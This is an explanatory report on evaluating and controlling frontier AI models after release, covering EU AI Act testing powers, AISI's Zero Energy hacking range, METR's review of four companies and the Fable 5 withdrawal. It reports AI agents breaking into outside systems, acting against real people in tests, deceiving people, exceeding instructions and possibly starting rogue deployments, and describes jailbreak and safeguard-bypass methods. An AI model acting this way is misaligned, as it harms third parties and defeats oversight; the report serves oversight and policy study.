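European authorities can demand access that customers and invited evaluators don't usually get. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act gives it the power to test these models (European Commission, *Article 92*, text as of 27 July 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details.

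The AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so only if the developer's written answers were not enough to show whether the developer was following the law, or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation of that risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

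The Commission has to send the developer a request for access that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The law sets no minimum or maximum period, so the Commission chooses the deadline case by case and can extend it if the developer gives good reasons. Before the request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, which would give the developer earlier warning.

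The access the Commission can demand includes the API, the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, so that a developer can't formally grant access but make the tests extremely slow. It can require the developer to stop logging what the testers do, if this is needed to protect the evaluation.

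The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the checks. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or through ordinary public procurement. It must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources an expert shares with a developer, as well as any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

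The 12-month rule could exclude the most experienced evaluators, because METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with the companies they would be examining. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they don't automatically disqualify an evaluator. If the Commission applied the rule strictly, it would avoid conflicts of interest but might have to rely on people who had never tested a leading model.

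An Article 92 evaluation amounts to an announced evaluation of a running model. The developer learns in advance why it is happening and by what date it must provide access, and it could use that time to tighten a filter. But once the testers have access, they can keep their questions and timing secret, particularly if logging is turned off. They could also compare the model's replies with ones they had collected earlier through ordinary accounts, which would expose some last-minute changes.

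### Inspections without notice

Article 60 of the AI Act allows unannounced inspections when companies test a high-risk AI system, such as software for ranking job applicants, in real-world conditions before putting it on the market. National market surveillance authorities can carry out these inspections on site or remotely. The article would not cover a general chatbot that millions of people already use.

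Under Article 75a, the AI Office can also inspect companies' premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This power applies to AI systems that the Office supervises directly, including products made by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. An on-site inspector could find out things that questioning the model would not reveal, such as whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring.

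### How far the EU has used its powers

By early December 2026 the Commission had requested information from developers but had not publicly used Article 92. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives the 29th. In some of the requests, the AI Office asked how developers used outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

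On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. An authority that relies on developers' reports will not learn of incidents the developers failed to notice.

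The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to begin in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reported.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some specialists think this exemption applies here. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The official's reading seems more sensible as policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but a court might not accept it.

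### What a check without notice gains and loses

When a check is unannounced, the developer can't prepare a special version or make last-minute fixes, so the tester gets the model that customers use. The tester also works with the same filters, system prompt and tools, which together determine what a user can do.

A model can recognise a test even if its developer was not told about it. Withholding notice also achieves little if the developer can spot the tester. A thousand similar questions about nerve agents from one new account look unusual, and a dishonest company could serve that account a safer version of the model. Testers can make themselves harder to spot by spreading their questions over several accounts and mixing them with everyday requests, if the terms of use allow it.

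Testing with the real safeguards in place is also the main drawback of spot checks, because the tester can't see what the model could do without them. If a model refuses 500 questions about growing a dangerous virus, the tester learns only that the safeguards blocked those 500 attempts.

Testers may also lose their accounts, because the developer's monitoring can flag their dangerous requests as misuse. If the developer closes an account after 20 of 500 questions, the testers have good evidence about the monitoring but haven't asked the remaining questions. Some developers may offer approved researchers an exemption, but those developers then know who is testing.

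Finally, a check on a released model can prevent further harm but may come too late for people already harmed. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, under a different law, the Digital Services Act. By then, manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material had appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

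### How often to check

Authorities can't check everything all the time. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the EU's evaluation unit at 36 staff. A simple formula shows how many checks it takes to make cheating unprofitable. Breaking a rule does not pay if:

saving < check rate × detection chance × penalty

Suppose a developer could save €2 million a month by secretly running a weaker filter than it had promised. A check would detect this 40% of the time, and the penalty would be €50 million. If the authority checks a share r of all months, the expected penalty for each month of cheating is r × 0.4 × €50 million, or €20r million. This exceeds the €2 million saving only if r is above 0.1, so the authority has to check more than 10% of months to make cheating unprofitable on average.

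The larger the fine, the smaller the share of months an authority has to check. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the fine were €15 million, the same authority would have to check more than a third of all months. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, and checking 2% of months would be enough. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, and the Commission has up to five years to impose one, so a company might reasonably discount the threat.

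The formula assumes that the developer knows it is breaking a rule and weighs the odds. That was not the case with the faulty test environments that Irregular built for Anthropic. A possible fine may encourage companies to look for such mistakes, but it can't deter mistakes that nobody has noticed. The formula also fails if the developer can recognise the inspector and behave well only then, because the chance of detection falls towards zero and no feasible number of checks can make up for that.

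For accidental faults, the more useful calculation is how long one is likely to last:

expected delay = average time between checks ÷ detection chance

If checks come at random times, once a month on average, and each has a 40% chance of finding the fault, the expected delay before it is found is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 months. With checks on a fixed day each month, the expected delay is about 2 months, because a new fault waits only half a month on average for its first check. Some delays are much longer than average. With random checks, there is a 9% chance that the fault is still undetected after six months.

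This assumes that a fault missed once is as likely as any other to turn up next time. Suppose instead that half of all faults have an 80% chance of turning up at each check, and the test cannot detect the other half. A new fault still has a 40% chance of turning up at the first check, but half of all faults will never turn up, however many checks are done. Inspectors can guard against this by changing their methods between checks.

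Both formulas are least useful for irreversible harm. A fine does not help someone who has died, and a company can't pay a penalty larger than its total assets. A delay of 2.5 months may be tolerable if the fault only produces rude replies. But if the fault lets users obtain instructions for a biological weapon, a single user who finds it on the first day could cause irreversible harm.

A rough calculation shows how the risk falls as checks become more frequent. Suppose a fault has about a 10% chance each month of causing an irreversible disaster, and that the developer fixes it as soon as someone finds it. With random monthly checks that each have a 40% chance of finding the fault, the chance that the disaster happens before the fault is found is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. Weekly checks would reduce it to about 5%, and daily checks to just under 1%. Even that may be far too high for a catastrophe,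 in which case the developer has to find the fault before release or have a safeguard that blocks the harm while the fault is undiscovered.

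## How evaluation continues after release

A pre-release test result can go out of date within weeks, even if the evaluators made no mistakes. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, users get better at drawing out the models' abilities, and attackers find new ways around the safeguards. Evaluators can test again whenever something important changes, or at regular intervals.

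### Why results go out of date

An update can change a model's abilities. For example, outside evaluators tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and AISI found that the newer one could complete a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

A new tool can change a model's capabilities as much as new weights can. Suppose evaluators find that a chatbot cannot plan an attack on a company because it lacks information about which software the company runs. If the developer later adds web search, the chatbot may be able to find this information, and the old result no longer applies.

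Users also get better at using a model with practice. Once it is public, thousands of people experiment with prompts and scaffolding, and the best of them may well get more out of it than a small evaluation team did in a week. Falling prices have a similar effect because users can afford to run an agent for longer than the evaluators did.

Test results for safeguards probably go out of date fastest. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Filters that had passed every earlier test might still fail against it. In October AISI reported that some developers of openly published protein models had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, which was effective, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Anyone who downloads such a model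 can fine-tune it, so a test of the original version is weak evidence about the versions people will be using a few months later.

### When to test again

In 2024 AISI proposed testing at the points in a model's life when the risk is likely to rise. It gave three triggers:

- The model overtakes the previous best on general capability benchmarks, either during training or after deployment.
- The developer changes the system significantly after deployment, for example by linking the model to other software or letting customers fine-tune it.
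- Somebody outside the company makes an advance that affects the model, such as a better agent framework or a new way around safeguards.

Outside evaluators cannot always tell when one of these triggers has occurred. They can see a published jailbreak and run benchmarks on a released model. But only the developer sees the scores during training, and it may change a model's tools or instructions without announcing it. Evaluators who rely on the triggers therefore need the developer to promise to notify them.

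AISI did not define a "significant" change. A developer that makes a small change every week might never make one that counts as significant, although 20 small changes could add up to a large one. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the current system with the version they last tested instead of with last week's version.

The benchmark trigger could also miss a specialised model that is mediocre overall but very good at one task, such as designing proteins. AISI acknowledged that by focusing on the strongest general-purpose systems, it could overlook others that pose a risk.

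AISI described the triggers as more sophisticated than its 2024 approach, and new models still seem to prompt most of its testing. In 2026 it published evaluations of several closed models and of models whose weights anyone can download, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In hacking tests, those two performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Evaluators of a closed model can use this gap to estimate how long its safeguards will matter, since a similar ability may be available without safeguards about half a year later.

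### A year of testing Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's work with CAISI and AISI shows how testing can continue through several versions of a system. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the work had begun with consultations and had grown over the next year into an ongoing partnership, with both institutes given access at various stages of development. Much of the work concerned constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks.

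Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of the filters before they went live, and the institutes tried to get past them. Its engineers used the findings to fix weaknesses or redesign parts of the system, then sent newer versions for the institutes to attack. The institutes tested several versions this way before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued to receive new ones afterwards. During critical phases, the teams were in contact every day and held frequent technical discussions. Daily contact is especially useful close to a release, when a tester who waits three days for an answer may lose much of the time available.

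Some of the institutes' findings would have been hard to reach in a single short test. The institutes built automated systems that refine an attack step by step, and used one to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. They also designed attacks around Anthropic's particular defences, disguising harmful requests as harmless text. Testers need time to learn how a system reacts before they can tailor attacks to it. Anthropic concluded that sustained work lets outside teams find more complex flaws than single evaluations do.

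Anthropic did not publish how many flaws each round of testing found, so outsiders cannot compare the partnership with a single evaluation that took the same number of hours. But there are good reasons to repeat tests regardless. The institutes found some flaws only after deployment, when a pre-release evaluation would already have ended. Repairs also need testing, because blocking one attack may make another possible or cause the filter to block harmless questions.

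Developers can do part of this work with little effort by saving old attacks and rerunning them. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found earlier. These tests can show whether an old flaw has returned, but people or automated systems still have to search for new kinds of attack.

Continued testing can also stop unexpectedly. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations in August 2026 after its agents acted against real people during a test. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of its evaluation work could resume. A developer can end the arrangement too. Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 less than a year after praising their partnership.

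### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. This one represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier ranges, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

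AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. It had to gain administrator control of the range's research systems without human help.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
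|---|---|---|
| **Completed runs that succeeded** | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| **Median time** | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| **Median cost** | $168 | $429 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same method that gives the rule of three. Even 78% would be a very large improvement over a model that never succeeded. But all the runs took place on one network, so they cannot show how often the models would succeed against others.

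A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the ones that face the outside world. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can break in. AISI plans to fix the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

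Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be in practice. AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

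AISI nevertheless considered the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the models' performance. Many real networks are also less secure than the simulated one. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

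A lower token limit could have greatly changed the result. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, the larger budget it used in experiments earlier in the year, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would have counted as failures.

This test took AISI five months to design, build and secure, which is too long for an ordinary evaluation window. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the median cost, 12 runs come to about $2,000, so evaluators can afford to repeat such a test on each new model.

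It is harder for evaluators to keep their tests difficult enough for the models. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but two did the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The range is still useful for finding out when other companies' models reach the same level, and AISI plans to test them.

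The December result also changed what outsiders knew about GPT-6 Astra, a model they had already evaluated. In September, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, it took control of a hardened network in every completed run. The findings are compatible because the targets differed, and Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened". Still, a company that had relied on the September evaluation had good reason to reconsider in December, even if the model had not changed.

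OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. AISI's report on Zero Energy came out two weeks later. These dates do not show when AISI ran the test or when OpenAI learned the results, and the public version of the model had safeguards that AISI's version lacked. Still, network defenders could not read the findings until after the model's release.

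### METR's review of four companies

Evaluators can also test on a schedule, without waiting for a release or a trigger. METR tried this in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about trends in the pace of progress.

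METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved any disclosures.

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or gone beyond their instructions, including some that companies had reported to it privately. METR focused more on these incidents than on standard propensity tests, which it gave little weight. An evaluator who only sees a model before release would have no such incidents to study.

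METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust.

The broad access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. A scheduled review can also include models that have no release date, and the evaluators do not have to finish before a launch. The main drawback is that a company could release a much stronger model the day after a review ends, and outsiders might not examine it until the next review.

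Periodic results go out of date too. METR published its report in May, nine weeks after the end of the period it had assessed. According to results cited by AISI, the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, when evaluators return after six months, models will be able to complete tasks about 2.7 times as long. Evaluators could combine scheduled reviews with shorter tests at each major release, if they have enough staff for both.

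METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but as of early December it is unclear whether the second round has begun. METR lists Amazon, which was not in the first report, among the companies it has worked with to pilot such assessments. This suggests the programme has grown, but not necessarily that a new round is under way. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

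### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives companies that sign it specific deadlines for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
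| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Attacks on infrastructure and computer systems probably have the shortest deadlines because they can spread to new victims while the authorities wait for information.

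The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so even a strict deadline is of little use if the developer is not looking for incidents. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated from April, but the company did not know about it until July. If the Code's five-day deadline applied to that case, the five days would have started roughly three months after the break-in.

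Signatories must therefore also monitor their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties, and watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. Developers use this information to decide whether their original reasons for considering the risks acceptable still hold. If something has seriously undermined those reasons, they must revise the model's safety report.

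For their most capable models, signatories also have to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions apply, for example, when the model has not changed or when the company will release a more capable one within a month. But an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone discovers a new jailbreak. The AI Office then depends on the developer to notice the jailbreak and recognise that it undermines the earlier assessment.

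### Does later testing excuse early release?

A promise of continued testing could encourage developers to release models too soon. A company that has run out of time could put off its remaining tests until after the launch, exposing the public to any danger those tests would have found. It may also respond less firmly to a bad result once it has customers, because withdrawing a product usually costs more than postponing it. If the company has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

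Some faults appear only when a model is in use. For example, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 greatly underestimated calculator hacking, mainly because the replay software differed from the live service. Testers also cannot try attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

These examples are a good reason to test after release, but not to postpone a test that could have been run beforehand. Zero Energy, for instance, does not need real users. If such a test is ready and the evaluator has access to the model, the developer gains little except time by leaving it until after the launch. Waiting may be acceptable for harms that are mild and easy to reverse, but it is much harder to defend for catastrophic ones.

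Developers could make such delays visible by publishing a list of unfinished tests with each new model and the date each result is due. Customers and regulators would then know which risks the developer had not yet examined, and could ask why it had not waited to release the model.

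## What can be done when a check finds a problem in a running model

When a check finds a fault in a model already in use, the developer can usually reduce the danger without withdrawing the model, by tightening a filter, passing risky requests to a weaker model, restricting access, or switching off a feature. In June 2026, however, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a fault three days after its release. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the fault was.

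### From a stricter filter to withdrawal

| Response | Who can order it | How fast it works | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a filter | The developer, or the European Commission as a "mitigation measure" | Hours to adjust an existing filter, days or weeks to train a new one | More harmless requests refused |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | The same | Almost at once if the developer has already built the switch | Worse answers on some subjects |
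| Limit who can use the model | The developer, the Commission, or the US Commerce Department for foreign nationals | Hours to remove users, longer to verify who may stay | Everyone outside the approved group loses access |
| Pause a feature, such as web access | The developer, or the Commission as a mitigation measure | Usually hours | Work that needs the feature stops |
| Withdraw the model | The developer or the Commission (a US export order had the same effect) | About five hours for Fable 5 | Everyone loses the service |

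Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" also catches more of the harmful ones. It can widen the margin after a scare, but that would also block more of programmers' ordinary work. OpenAI sometimes pauses a doubtful reply while a larger model reads the conversation, so a legitimate user may face only a short delay.

Restricting a model to certain users works well only if the developer knows who its users are. A company with a list of approved organisations can cut off everyone else in an afternoon, but one with millions of anonymous accounts may have to keep the model available to all of them or withdraw it entirely.

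### Why published weights cannot be recalled

All of these responses depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, run it without filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The developer can take down its download page, and hosting companies can stop offering the model, but neither can delete the copies on other people's machines. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still use export controls at certain chokepoints. These may slow the model's spread, but they do not restore the developer's control over it.

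### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that officials had not objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

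According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

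The government's main complaint was about Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic told the broadcaster that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations.

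Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the finding narrow and said it was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

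This comparison is good evidence that the results in the report were not unusually dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because someone who got past the filter could then have asked for something that only Fable 5 could do. Fox Business reported that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, but Anthropic found that it exposed none of the abilities unique to that model.

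Anthropic trained a new filter with the government's help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8, but it also flags harmless coding work more often. Opus 4.8 had also found the same vulnerabilities, so users lose Fable 5's additional ability on blocked requests but may still get the results that had alarmed officials.

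On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### What earlier testing could have caught

The US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and it warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

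Another week of the same testing might therefore have found Amazon's bypass, but Anthropic would probably have classed it as one of the expected minor faults and released the model anyway. It would have helped more to let Amazon and other large partners attack the finished filters before launch, and to agree with the government on which results would justify a delay.

Two kinds of evidence would do much to settle the matter. Records from before the launch could show whether any tester had tried similar requests and how seriously Anthropic took the results. An independent group could also apply the bypass to increasingly hard tasks, including some that only Mythos 5 can do, and give the same tasks to weaker models. If Fable 5 still refused the hardest ones, Anthropic was right to call the finding narrow. CAISI was well placed to do this, having tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic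 reported that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gave no figures.

### GPT-5.6 and staged release

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July after 13 days of limited access (Quartz, 2026).

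A staged release lets a developer keep testing a model during early use. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. It had already used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and human testers continued their attacks during the preview. OpenAI also planned to reproduce each new jailbreak, fix it and add it to later tests.

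Trusted partners are good at finding wrongly blocked work because they bring real tasks to the model. They reveal much less about misuse by criminals, who would send very different requests. The search for faults also continued despite the staged release. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that by August a jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article calls for better ways for outside researchers to report such flaws.

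A staged release could still have made the Fable 5 episode much less disruptive. Anthropic had first given selected organisations an earlier Mythos model, but without Fable 5's stricter filters, so that release could not test how well the filters worked. If Amazon had found the bypass during a two-week preview of Fable 5 itself, Anthropic could have fixed it before most customers depended on the model.

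OpenAI objected to making government-controlled access the long-term default, because it keeps useful tools from customers and from the people who defend computer networks.

### Who can restrict a model

In the Fable 5 case, the US government used export controls, which it had never before used to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, and are poorly suited to taking a whole service offline, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Commerce Department publicly explains many of its restrictions, but it published no such explanation for this one. It settled the matter in a private agreement under which Anthropic would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

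OpenAI limited its release in response to a request, not a comparable order. It agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act, as of 27 July 2026, explicitly empowers the European Commission to ask developers to comply with their duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model under Article 92 and found a serious, well-supported concern about a large-scale risk. The text does not attach this condition to withdrawal, although a court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

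The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers commitments to address a large-scale risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that ignores a requested measure risks a fine. The article sets no timetable. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical talks, so a European withdrawal would probably take much longer than an afternoon. It would also apply only to the EU market, whereas the American order reached foreign users everywhere.

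### Is the American practice a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy organisation, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides when companies may release their strongest models. He thinks no single step amounts to licensing, but that the Fable 5 order, the delay of GPT-5.6 and its later approval together do. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

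In the President's executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary testing framework, the administration denies that anything in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials also described the export controls as a last resort after hours of failed talks.

The disclaimer covers only what that section authorises and leaves the government's export powers untouched. Officials' statements also weaken the denial. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. By July, the arrangement looked in practice like a licensing requirement for models that strong, but it lacked the published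 criteria and deadlines that would let a company know how to get a licence.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers review before release reasonable in principle but objects to the secrecy. Governments have long published the technical thresholds at which export rules apply to encryption and computer hardware, while keeping their own assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided the power is based on a law with a fair and transparent process.

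### Acting at once or waiting for a fuller check

An authority that acts on a hasty check may needlessly take away a useful service. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns, and people who defend networks also lost access to it. If the authority waits for a fuller check, attackers may have days or weeks to exploit a real fault.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users lose 1 unit of benefit a day if a model is suspended, but only 0.05 units if it runs with a stricter filter that prevents 90% of the harm. The expected daily loss from each option is the benefit users lose plus the chance that the fault is serious times the harm that still gets through.

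| Daily harm if the fault is serious | Chance that it is serious | Leave the model running | Stricter filter | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06 | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 2.05 | 1 |

The filter has the lowest expected loss in the first three cases. Suspension has the lowest only when the possible harm is very large and the fault is quite likely to be serious. "Harm" here should mean harm beyond what attackers could do with other available models. If eight other models give the same answer, suspending this one prevents very little harm.

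The filter also has to be ready before a problem is found. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it and CAISI examined the bypass, though this would have worked only if its filters still recognised such questions. Accounts of the talks describe a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model, with no such interim step. Developers could prepare and test one before each release, so that nobody has to design it during a 90-minute ultimatum.

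When an authority suspends a model before investigating, a deadline for the investigation would limit the damage from a false alarm. Fable 5's users had no way of knowing how long its suspension would last.

### A shared scale of severity

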